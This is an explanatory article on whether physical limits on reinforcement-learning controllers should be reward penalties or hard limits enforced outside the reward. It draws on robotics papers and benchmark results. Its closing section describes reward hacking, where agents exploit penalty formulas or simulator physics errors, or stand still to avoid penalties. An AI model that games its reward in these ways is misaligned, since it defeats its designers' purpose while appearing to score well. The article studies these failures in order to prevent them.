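# Should physical limits on AI agents be penalties in the reward or hard limits enforced from outside?

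## What is the difference between penalising a physical violation and preventing it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical score that measures how good its results are. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms, racing drones and, in simulation, hypersonic aircraft. These machines all have physical limits, such as how hot a motor can get or how far a joint can turn. A designer has two basic ways to keep the program within such a limit. One is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the score whenever the program breaks the limit. The other is a hard limit, a separate mechanism that stops a forbidden command from taking effect, whatever the program has learned. The program can still break the limit under a penalty, but a working hard limit prevents it from doing so.

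### How an agent learns

The learning program goes by the name of agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation (for a robot arm, the angle and speed of every joint), and chooses an action, such as the torque, or turning force, that each motor should apply. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the learned rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

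G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps in the future counts for about 37% of its value.

A penalty is one term in the sum of rewards, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. Rewards are also discounted at every step, so later ones count for less. A controller that acts fifty times a second takes a hundred steps in two seconds, so a gearbox failure months away has almost no weight in the sum today. For wear to affect the policy, the designer has to either penalise the overload when it happens or prevent it.

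An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which can damage an expensive robot, so most robot learning starts in a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the usual reasons: a simulated robot can fail safely and run faster than real time, and modern software can run thousands of copies at once. But a simulator only approximates physics, and a policy may score well in it "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". The same policy can then be useless or dangerous on a real robot.

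### Three kinds of physical limit

Some limits are laws of nature, such as the conservation of energy. A robot cannot break them, so no penalty is needed. Software can break them, however. To save computing time, simulators represent the contact between two bodies as a few points or springs, and Aljalbout and colleagues list spurious internal forces among the results. An agent's plan, or the model of the world it has learned from data, can also break physical laws. These violations exist only in the software, so the designer has to deal with them there.

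Feasibility limits concern what a particular machine can do. A spinning electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the faster it turns, the less torque it can produce. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, written for the physics simulator MuJoCo, gives the relation as τ = (K/R)(v − Kω), where τ is torque, v the supply voltage, ω the speed, R the electrical resistance and K a constant of the motor. Torque is greatest at standstill and falls linearly to zero at ω = v/K. If the commanded torque is higher than this limit, the motor does not produce the excess. In other cases the machine rejects the command. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the company's arm raises an error and stops if the first point of a commanded path is too far from the arm's actual position.

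Safe operating limits are different because a machine can exceed them, at the risk of damage. A motor's continuous current is the most it can carry indefinitely without overheating. Google DeepMind notes that the short-term peak is typically five to ten times higher. Heat grows with the square of the current, so five times the continuous current produces 25 times the heat. In the simplest version of the thermal model, with constant resistance, a motor that starts cold at that current reaches its maximum safe temperature after about 4% of its thermal time constant, or roughly 25 seconds if that constant is ten minutes.

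The choice between penalising and preventing is most open for safe operating limits. A short burst of excess torque might save a stumbling robot from a fall, and the designer can weigh that benefit against the extra heat. But a motor winding should never reach the temperature at which it fails, so that limit is not open to trade-offs. With a feasibility limit, the designer chooses only what should happen to a command that the machine cannot execute anyway.

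Simulators sometimes treat a limit that a motor should not exceed as one that it cannot exceed. The current ceiling in MuJoCo's motor model corresponds to the continuous thermal limit, which a real motor can exceed temporarily but the simulated one cannot. A policy trained with that ceiling never encounters the consequences of an overload, because the simulation prevents overloads. MuJoCo offers a separate temperature model for designers who want to simulate peak currents and their consequences.

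### Limits on actions and limits on states

A cap on torque limits a single action, so checking it only requires comparing the command with the maximum. A cap on a joint's angle limits the state, and it is harder to enforce because the joint may be moving too fast to stop by the time it reaches the forbidden angle.

The specification for the Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm, shows one way to turn a state limit into an action limit. The arm's allowed joint speed depends on how much room is left. For the first joint, with d standing for the remaining angle in radians, the rule is:

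maximum speed = min(2.62, max(0, √(2 × 6.0 × d) − 0.66)) radians per second

The square root is the highest speed from which the joint can stop within d at a steady deceleration of 6 radians per second squared, and subtracting 0.66 leaves a margin. One radian from the end of its range, the joint may move at its full speed of 2.62 radians per second. The limit falls to about 1.79 at half a radian and 0.44 at a tenth of a radian, and within the last two degrees or so the joint may not move towards the stop at all. A speed of 2 radians per second, harmless in the middle of the range, is therefore forbidden near the end.

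*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) addresses a harder case of the same problem. The simulated aircraft has two controls, throttle and angle of attack (the angle at which the body meets the air). Keeping both within their ranges is easy, but the aircraft also has to stay below a maximum heating rate. In the model, heating grows with the cube of speed, so 10% more speed means 33% more heating. A throttle setting can therefore be acceptable now and still take the aircraft into a state where every available action breaks some limit. Rastgoftar's method removes such actions as well as those that break a limit immediately. The remaining actions keep the aircraft in its safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions can hold the system within its limits indefinitely. The guarantee applies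 to a simplified model that divides the continuous range of flight conditions into a finite number of cells. Most of the work in building a hard limit on states is finding which actions keep the system in its safe set.

### One torque limit, written two ways

The last three joints of the Franka arm have a torque limit of 12 newton-metres (Nm). Suppose an agent controls one of them and earns a task reward r for bringing a tool to its target. Written as a penalty, the limit changes the reward:

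r′ = r − w × max(0, |τ| − 12)

The designer chooses the weight w. With w = 0.1 per newton-metre, a torque of 15 Nm incurs a penalty of 0.3. If the extra torque brings the tool to its target sooner, and that adds 0.5 to the reward, the agent gains a net 0.2 by breaking the limit. Training will then push the agent to break it, and the penalty does not stop the 15 Nm from reaching the joint.

Written as a restriction, the limit leaves the reward alone and changes the command:

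τ applied = min(12, max(−12, τ))

The agent still outputs 15 Nm, and the joint receives 12 Nm. Task reward cannot change this, because the formula does not include reward. But commands of 12, 15 and 40 Nm all have the same result, so the agent does not learn from the reward to keep its own output below 12 Nm.

Practical software combines the two. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd*, part of a framework for training robots in simulation, calculates the torque that a command calls for and clips it to the motor's maximum before applying it, so the simulated joint never exceeds its limit. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* provides a penalty equal to the difference between the calculated torque and the applied torque. This is an intervention penalty, meaning that the agent is penalised when its command triggers the restriction. Isaac Lab's *Source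 code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* makes the same comparison and ends the trial if the two torques differ. A designer can use any combination of the three. The clipping protects a real arm only if that arm's controller also clips the torque.

### The devices in between

Designers have more to choose from than a subtraction and a clip. The common devices are these:

- A fixed penalty subtracts an amount from the reward each time the agent breaks the limit, at a weight that stays the same throughout training.
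- A multiplier is a penalty weight that training raises while the agent is breaking the limit and lowers when there is slack.
- Ending the episode, or trial, takes away the reward that the agent could still have earned in it.
- Masking removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices before it chooses.
- Replacement substitutes a known safe action, such as braking, for a forbidden one.
- Projection substitutes the nearest permitted action for a forbidden one, as the torque clip does.
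- A hardware cut-out stops the machine when a command or a measurement crosses a limit.

With a fixed penalty the designer chooses a weight, whereas with a multiplier the designer chooses how much violation to allow. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, point out that a fixed weight determines how violations trade off against task performance but doesn't let the designer set the resulting level of violation. If a multiplier is used and the agent may break the torque limit on 1% of steps but currently does so on 5%, each update increases the multiplier in proportion to the excess of four percentage points. The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. Because the budget applies to an average, a policy can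 satisfy it with ninety-nine clean runs and one very bad one. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for quantities that are only preferences, but they do object to them for requirements, because a fixed weight lets the agent trade violations for reward.

Ending the episode after a violation works through the reward, as a penalty does, even though it looks stricter. The forbidden action has already happened, and the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded version to train a four-legged robot called Solo-12. A violation scales down all later reward without resetting the simulation. The size of the reduction depends on how large the violation is compared with the largest recent ones. If the maximum loss for a limit is 25% and the robot exceeds that limit by half the recent maximum, it loses 12.5% of its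 future reward. The grading lets the robot learn to recover from a violation, which a complete cut-off would not teach it.

Masking, replacement and projection all act before the machine moves. A component that checks each proposed action and changes the unsafe ones is a safety filter, sometimes called a shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts the methods with hard guarantees into these three groups and adds that their guarantees require a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system might do.

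A cut-out needs much less knowledge but is cruder. Hyundai Robotics' *joint limit parameter*, a page from a robot manual, describes monitoring joint angle, speed and torque against set limits and triggering a safety stop immediately on a violation. Such a stop reacts only after a measured limit has been crossed, so it shortens the violation but does not prevent it from starting. Franka Robotics' controller adjusts a commanded path to respect recommended conditions, but aborts the motion if the command violates a necessary one, such as by changing the desired torque faster than 1,000 Nm per second.

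### What "soft" and "hard" refer to

"Soft" and "hard" describe how a designer enforces a limit, though engineers often use the words as if they described the limit itself. In the example above, the same 12 Nm limit is soft in the reward and hard in the clip. Barrier functions, formulas whose values show whether a state lies inside the safe region, can also be used in either way. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) groups methods by where such functions enter the learning process. Some methods put them in the reward, where they shape what the agent learns, and others put them in a filter that changes the agent's actions.

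Papers differ in what they mean by a "hard" limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues call a limit hard if breaking it can lose the robot all its future reward (knee collisions, for example), and soft if the maximum loss is smaller (motor torque). *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same definitions. Both methods enforce limits only during training, through the reward, so they don't stop the trained policy from exceeding a "hard" limit. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the word for guarantees that hold during both training and operation. Only this stricter sense matches a hard limit enforced by a mechanism outside the reward.

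One system can use both kinds of enforcement. In Rastgoftar's flight controller, a mask removes inadmissible actions regardless of reward, while the reward encourages the aircraft to hold its cruise conditions and return to them after straying. Krasowski and colleagues found that training went better in their experiments when they added a penalty each time the filter had to act.

### Three tests

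The simplest test of any of these arrangements is how often the system breaks the limit, and by how much. Both need to be measured during training as well as afterwards, because a method that breaks limits thousands of times while learning may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

A robot that stands still seldom overloads its motors, so compliance means little unless task performance is measured too. Chane-Sane and colleagues report both for simulated walking on flat ground, averaged over four training runs. Their graded method earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, against 593 and 8% for N-P3O, an existing constrained-learning method. The reward was zero when they made every limit hard, as they define it, and also when they used an older method that cuts off all future reward at any violation. Their table gives no violation rate for either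 of these. The comparison covers one robot and comes from the developers of the graded method, but it shows that strict limits can prevent an agent from learning the task.

The third test is behaviour under changed conditions, such as a heavier load, a worn gearbox or the move from simulator to machine. For the last of these, Aljalbout and colleagues define a performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. Return alone can mislead, because a policy may keep up its task reward on a worn machine by driving the motors harder, so compliance has to be measured again under the new conditions. The measure of success may also not carry over to the real machine. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that gets credit for inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

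## Can a large enough penalty do the work of a hard limit?

Suppose a robot arm earns 1.0 a minute while it stays within its torque limit and 1.4 a minute while it exceeds the limit. A penalty of 0.5 a minute reduces the 1.4 to 0.9, so an agent that maximises reward will comply. If the designer then doubles the task reward to speed up learning but leaves the penalty unchanged, complying earns 2.0 a minute and exceeding the limit earns 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3. The penalty no longer deters the agent. To do so, it would have to be more than 0.8 a minute, up from 0.4 before the change.

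The size of the penalty needed depends on how much the agent can gain by breaking the limit. The designer rarely knows this before training, and the gain can grow as the agent becomes more skilled.

### Rare accidents

Many violations happen by chance. An agent maximises expected reward, so a penalty counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose swinging the arm quickly adds 0.2 to the reward at every step, with a 0.001 chance per step that the arm hits its end stop and incurs a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 a step, which is half the gain. Over a thousand steps, the agent can expect one collision and still finish 100 ahead. The penalty would have to exceed 200 to deter the agent. If the chance of a collision were one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 200,000.

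An agent learns about a large collision penalty only by having collisions. If the chance of a collision is one in a million per step, about 37% of training runs of a million steps would include no collision, and the size of the penalty would make no difference in those runs. When a collision does occur, a penalty that large can discourage the agent from exploring.

Early research on self-driving cars shows how far penalties can fall short. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published papers. One check compares a crash, a car that stays parked and a completed trip. In a made-up example, a completed trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. Driving then scores better on average than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. To lower that threshold to one trip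 in 100,000, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty to about a million.

Seven of the nine reward functions examined in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gave a crash a higher score than staying parked. When a completed trip scores higher still, driving beats parking at any crash rate. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher than parking at 2,000 times a drunk teenager's crash rate. The trained cars did not necessarily crash that often, since they could still score higher by crashing less. But researchers had tuned the weights by trial and error, which did not show them what crash rate their numbers implied. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds fault with how driving rewards combine safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules into one score.

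### A limit that no fixed weight can find

Even without randomness, a fixed penalty weight can fail whatever its size. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem small enough to solve by hand. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. Here x can represent how hard a machine works, cos x the time it wastes and sin x the load on its motor. As x rises, the wasted time falls and the load grows, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin 0.6, or about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

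Now replace the limit with a penalty of weight c on the load, and minimise

cos x + c × sin x

At x = 0 this sum is 1, and at x = π/2 it is c. In between, it stays above the lower of these two values, so the minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the best choice is π/2, where the load is 1.0, the same as with no limit. If c is above 1, the best choice is 0, where the machine stays within the limit by doing no work. If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie, so no value of c leads to 0.64.

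The textbook choice of weight, the Lagrange multiplier, does not help either. It is the weight at which the slope of the sum is zero at the correct answer, which here is c = 0.75. But the slope is zero there because the sum peaks at 1.25, its highest value anywhere in the range.

The shape of the trade-off causes this. Plotting cos x against sin x gives a quarter-circle that bulges away from the corner where both are low, so a weighted sum of the two is always lowest at one end of the curve. Ramirez and colleagues state the general rule that fixed weights can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight around the curve. In convex problems, every point lies on the envelope, so some weight reaches it. Problems that involve neural networks are rarely convex, and checking the curve near the limit would require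 solving the constrained problem first.

### Charging only for the excess

Classical optimisation has a reply to this example. The penalty above charges for all of the load, including the part that the limit permits. A designer can charge for the excess alone:

cos x + w × max(0, sin x − 0.6)

The penalty is zero up to x = arcsin 0.6, or about 0.64, and raising x to that point lowers the total to 0.8. Beyond it, the graph of the total is an arch, so the lowest value is at one of the arch's two ends. The total at the far end is 0.4w, which is more than 0.8 when w exceeds 2. For any w above 2, the best choice is therefore exactly x = arcsin 0.6, and mathematicians call such a penalty exact.

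| Weight | Best x when the penalty covers all of sin x | Best x when it covers only the excess over 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | π/2, over the limit | π/2, over the limit |
| 1.5 | 0, needlessly cautious | π/2, over the limit |
| 2.5 | 0, needlessly cautious | 0.64, correct |
| 10 | 0, needlessly cautious | 0.64, correct |

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess over a limit from their criticism. The Franka arm's torque penalty is of this kind, since it applied only to torque above 12 newton-metres, so the cosine example does not count against it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) extend the idea to learning agents in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if the penalty weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the best compliant solution, the policy their training method converges to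 also solves the constrained problem.

In theory, then, a large enough penalty can keep an agent within a limit, but it is hard to find out how large that penalty must be. The threshold of 2 came from comparing the best permitted x with the best forbidden one. A robot designer would need the same comparison for every way the robot might break the limit, and those numbers are not available before training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the related point that the right weights depend on how the environment responds to actions, which the learner does not know in advance.

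The threshold also depends on the task reward and the limit. If the designer doubles the task term to 2 cos x, the weight has to exceed 4. If the limit changes from 0.6 to 0.9, the weight has to exceed about 4.4, even though the new limit is looser. The machine can then exceed the limit by at most 0.1, so the penalty per unit of excess has to be larger to cancel the gain. If a tiny excess can bring a large reward, such as a bonus for finishing the job, the weight needed can be enormous. The designer can instead add a fixed penalty for any violation, but that penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain.

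Choosing a huge weight to be safe also has a drawback. Training relies on estimates of reward and cost, and Hazra and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error that grows in proportion to the weight.

In practice, designers find a penalty weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a workable weight by repeatedly halving the range took seven complete training runs. In another test, they required a classifier to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest overshot the target, pushing it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search would probably find a weight that works. Neither test involves a physical machine, and both penalize the whole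 quantity instead of only the amount by which it broke the limit, but a designer searching for a torque weight also needs one training run per guess.

### Letting training set the weight

A multiplier spares the designer this search, because training adjusts the weight. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost c as well as a reward r at every step. The cost might be 1 whenever a motor is over its limit and 0 otherwise. With a budget d, the problem is:

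maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the average over all the ways a run might unfold. The agent trains on the combined reward r − λc, where λ is the multiplier. After each batch of experience, the program compares the measured cost C with the budget and updates λ with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05. The designer still chooses a step size, which affects how well training solves the problem but doesn't change the problem. In the classifier test, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as step sizes, and 15 of them hit the 70% target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest while satisfying the requirement. Each run took about 5% more computation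 for the classifier and under 2% more for the network with half its parameters removed.

A stated budget is also easier to audit than a penalty weight. Anyone can compare a measured overload rate with a permitted rate of 1%, and a designer who raises the permitted rate to 3% has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

Multipliers have their own problems, including delay. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a multiplier starts to rise only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and then takes time to reach a useful level. Meanwhile the cost overshoots, and it may swing back and forth around the budget. They add a barrier term, a penalty that begins while the policy is still within budget and grows as the remaining room shrinks. Other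 designers damp the multiplier by making it respond to the current gap between cost and budget as well as the accumulated gap.

### What a limit on average cost permits

An average of training rewards and multipliers might seem open to the objection from the cosine example, since for any given λ the agent is again maximising a weighted sum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, show why the objection does not apply directly. For each λ, take the highest value that any policy can reach of

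average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

This value is at least the best reward obtainable within the budget, because the second term subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy within budget and may add to it. The lowest such value over all λ is therefore an upper bound on the best compliant reward. In non-convex problems there is usually a gap between the two. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has no gap if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every requirement with room to spare (Slater's condition). They also show that the result holds approximately for policies represented by a sufficiently flexible neural network.

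The proof depends on mixing policies. For any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose discounted visits to each combination of state and action are a blend of theirs in that proportion. Its average reward and average cost are blended in the same proportion. Mixing the policies at two points on the curve of best reward for each level of cost can therefore reach any point on the straight line between them, so the curve never dips below that line.

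In the cosine example, suppose the policy chooses x = 0 40% of the time and x = π/2 the other 60%. The average of sin x is then 0.6, so the policy meets the limit on average. The average of cos x is 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the best always-compliant choice achieves. This mixture is the optimum for the constrained problem, but it breaks the limit 60% of the time, and by the largest possible amount. If sin x were the load on a gearbox that fails above 0.6, the optimal policy would destroy the gearbox.

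The multiplier update produces the same mixture over time. While λ is below 1, the best response is π/2, and the excess of 0.4 pushes λ up. Once λ passes 1, the best response is 0, and the slack of 0.6 pulls λ back down. The two movements balance when the agent spends 60% of its updates at π/2 and 40% at 0. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either one that always breaks the limit or one that never does any work. Ramirez and colleagues confirm that plain updates do not converge on this problem. With enough damping, the updates did find arcsin 0.6, and the same method found the correct answer at every other limit they tested. Such damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a direct penalty on the violation, the same feature that made the exact penalty work.

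Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same alternation in a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every move achieves this, but no fixed weights reliably lead to it. If a region has a higher reward than the base, the agent stays there for good. If both regions have lower rewards, the agent returns to the base on every second move and visits at least one region too rarely. If all three rewards are equal, every policy scores the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. Updating the multipliers continually shifts the agent's preference towards whichever region it has neglected, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues feed the multipliers to the policy as part of its state and keep updating them after training, while the agent works. They prove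 that the resulting behaviour meets the requirements in the long run. That suits a patrol, where time in one region makes up for time in another, but it does not suit a limit on motor temperature, because staying cool later does not repair a motor that has burnt out.

Trained agents show the same problem. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards. When they limited the average cost, the average came out slightly below the budget, but individual episodes often exceeded it, sometimes by more than double. They then limited the average excess, counting only the cost above the budget in each episode. The excess fell almost to zero, for a relatively small loss of reward. As with the repair in the cosine example, low-cost episodes no longer cancel out the bad ones.

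A designer can go further and set the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if there are no violations. But the average cost can then never fall below the budget, so Paternain and colleagues' theorem no longer applies and the multiplier update can never lower λ. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this makes the outcome depend heavily on λ's starting value. If λ starts too low, the agent may remain unsafe, and if it starts too high, the agent may stay overcautious for the rest of training.

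### How often trained agents comply

Wagner and colleagues tested a zero budget on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots widely used to compare safe-learning methods. In five tasks, a robot moves around, pushes an object or drives to a goal among hazards or boundaries, and in the other two it has to obey a speed limit. Each method had five training runs per task, each lasting 20 million steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation. The first two methods add a multiplier to standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own method and has no multiplier. Each of its updates aims for at least a fixed fraction (75% in these tests) of the largest cost reduction available, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

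| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling | 86% | 81% | 99% |
| Point robot, pushing | 59% | 78% | 79% |
| Car, pushing | 65% | 89% | 71% |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 47% | 79% | 68% |
| Car, reaching goals | 45% | 75% | 66% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 58% | 60% | 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 57% | 33% | 98% |

Averages like these can hide large differences between training runs. For PPO-Lagrangian on the hopper, the standard deviation across the five runs was 44 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with an average of 58%. Some runs must have produced a robot that nearly always obeyed the speed limit, and others a robot that rarely did.

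A high compliance rate also doesn't mean that the robot was useful. TRPO-Lagrangian complied more often than SB-TRPO on three tasks but earned far less reward on all three. Constrained policy optimisation, another established method, tries to keep every update within the budget. It completed between 77% and 100% of episodes without a violation, but its reward, counting only those episodes, was negative on five of the seven tasks. No method came close to perfect compliance on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues, who developed the method with the best overall results, attribute part of the shortfall to problems all the methods share, such as noisy estimates and violations too infrequent to learn from. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment, which in effect concedes that training pressure alone does not deliver a hard limit.

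The results look much better when safety is judged by whether average cost stays within a budget. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster set of simulated tasks and trained eight methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, for 500 million steps each and normally with ten runs. They count a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode is below 25. Where each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a "safe" robot can therefore average nearly 25 speeding steps per episode.

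By this measure, ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, was safe on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. With a fixed penalty for cost subtracted from the reward, it was safe on seven, three and two tasks, respectively. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on seven tasks at the easiest level and all eight at the other two. The cost rose above the threshold under the fixed penalty as the tasks grew harder, while PPO-Lagrangian kept adjusting its multiplier in response to the cost.

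PPO-Lagrangian was safe somewhat more often than P3O and FOCOPS, but it performed worse. It earned the highest reward of any safe method on only two of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, both at the easiest level. P3O did so on eight and FOCOPS on six. P3O raises a penalty weight to a fixed ceiling, and FOCOPS restricts how each update may change the policy.

Tomilin and colleagues also compared four constrained methods throughout training, on the easiest level of a task in which a humanoid has to keep to a speed limit. All four finished within the budget, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself.

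Developers disagree about how sensitive multiplier methods are to their settings. Hazra and colleagues call them very sensitive. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPO-Lagrangian and found that its cost stayed close to the budget under most of them, while its reward changed much more. The disagreement may come partly from the budgets. A multiplier with a budget of 25 can rise or fall, whereas one with Wagner and colleagues' budget of zero can only rise.

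### Where a fixed penalty is enough

Fixed penalties can still be a reasonable choice. They need one extra term in the reward, work with any standard learning algorithm, and leave nothing else to tune or keep stable. A multiplier may need damping, which adds more settings, and it may keep fluctuating if estimates of the constrained quantity are noisy. Even Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often produces an adequate result. At the easiest level of CRAX, the fixed penalty met the threshold on as many tasks as PPO-Lagrangian did. A designer with a simple task, a fast simulator and a stable reward may find a good weight in a few runs and not need a more elaborate method.

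Fixed penalties are also the natural choice when there is no threshold to enforce. Energy use, noise and jerky movement are undesirable, but often no particular amount counts as failure. Wear can be similar within the safe range. Turning such a quantity into a constraint would mean choosing an arbitrary threshold. CRAX uses both methods in a task where a six-legged robot has to walk with certain feet off the ground. The cost budget covers the requirement about the feet, while the robot's effort is a fixed penalty in the reward, equal to half the sum of the squared motor commands. The penalty's weight sets how much extra effort a faster walk is worth.

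## How do agents exploit penalties and errors in simulated physics?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a robot arm penalized for overloading its motors can avoid every penalty by never moving. Hard limits have a similar weakness, because an agent may find an error in the mechanism that enforces them. Agents have found such errors in simulated physics, which enforces hard limits by determining which motions are possible.

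### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The true reward covers everything the designer cares about, and the proxy is the formula that the agent trains on. Let J(π) stand for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

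A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can raise its score by switching from one policy to another that does worse by the designer's standard. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are extremely rare. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial case where one of the rewards gives every policy the same score.

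The simplest version of the proof uses coin tosses. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. Suppose also that a third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy by the proxy, but only as good as a 40% chance by the true reward. Switching from a fair coin to the third policy then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable. To rule this out, both rewards must put every policy at the same percentage, which makes their rankings identical.

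Robot rewards often consist of a task term minus a weighted penalty, r − wc. Suppose the right weight is 2 but the designer sets it to 1. Policy A earns 10 on the task with two overloads, and policy B earns 7 with none. A then scores 8 and B scores 7, so A ranks higher, even though A would score only 6 with the right weight. The theorem implies that as long as the agent can vary its task reward and its overloads independently, every weight except the right one puts some pair of policies in the wrong order.

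The designer cannot work out from the theorem how much harm to expect. If only the weight is wrong, the loss from preferring the worse of two policies is at most the error in the weight times the difference in their overloads. In the example, this maximum is 1 × 2 = 2, and the actual loss is 1. The maximum does not apply if the formula leaves out something that matters, such as heat. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a reward with missing features can, under certain assumptions, make the true reward arbitrarily low.

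A hackable reward may also never be hacked in practice, because training may never find the bad policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and propose another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states as a formula. The new definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as a robot's existing controller. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A new controller therefore counts as a hack only if it is worse than the one it replaced, not if it is merely less good than it could be.

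Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent hacking by limiting which policies are possible or by controlling how training optimises. Limiting the policies can work, because they prove that any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour allows proxy rewards that are unhackable even though they don't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, a cleaning robot might choose which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that are equally important. A reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

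This is only a partial argument for hard limits on machines. A torque clip or a mask still leaves infinitely many policies, and the theorem also applies to those. But a limit can remove the behaviour that the two rewards score differently. If they differ only on overloads, and a limit makes overloads impossible, they score every remaining policy the same.

### Standing still and crashing early

A robot that does nothing incurs no penalties for overloads, impacts or effort. If a beginner's attempts at walking earn 0.5 for progress and lose 2 in penalties, standing still scores 1.5 higher. The agent may stop trying before it walks well enough for the progress reward to exceed the penalties.

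Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, encountered a version of this problem with simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. A generative model learned to imitate recorded traffic, rather than learning by trial and error, and a user could steer it towards a better score for safety, staying on the road, speed or acceleration. Each score was a sum of penalties. The speed score fell as a road user moved or turned faster, so a stationary road user had a perfect score.

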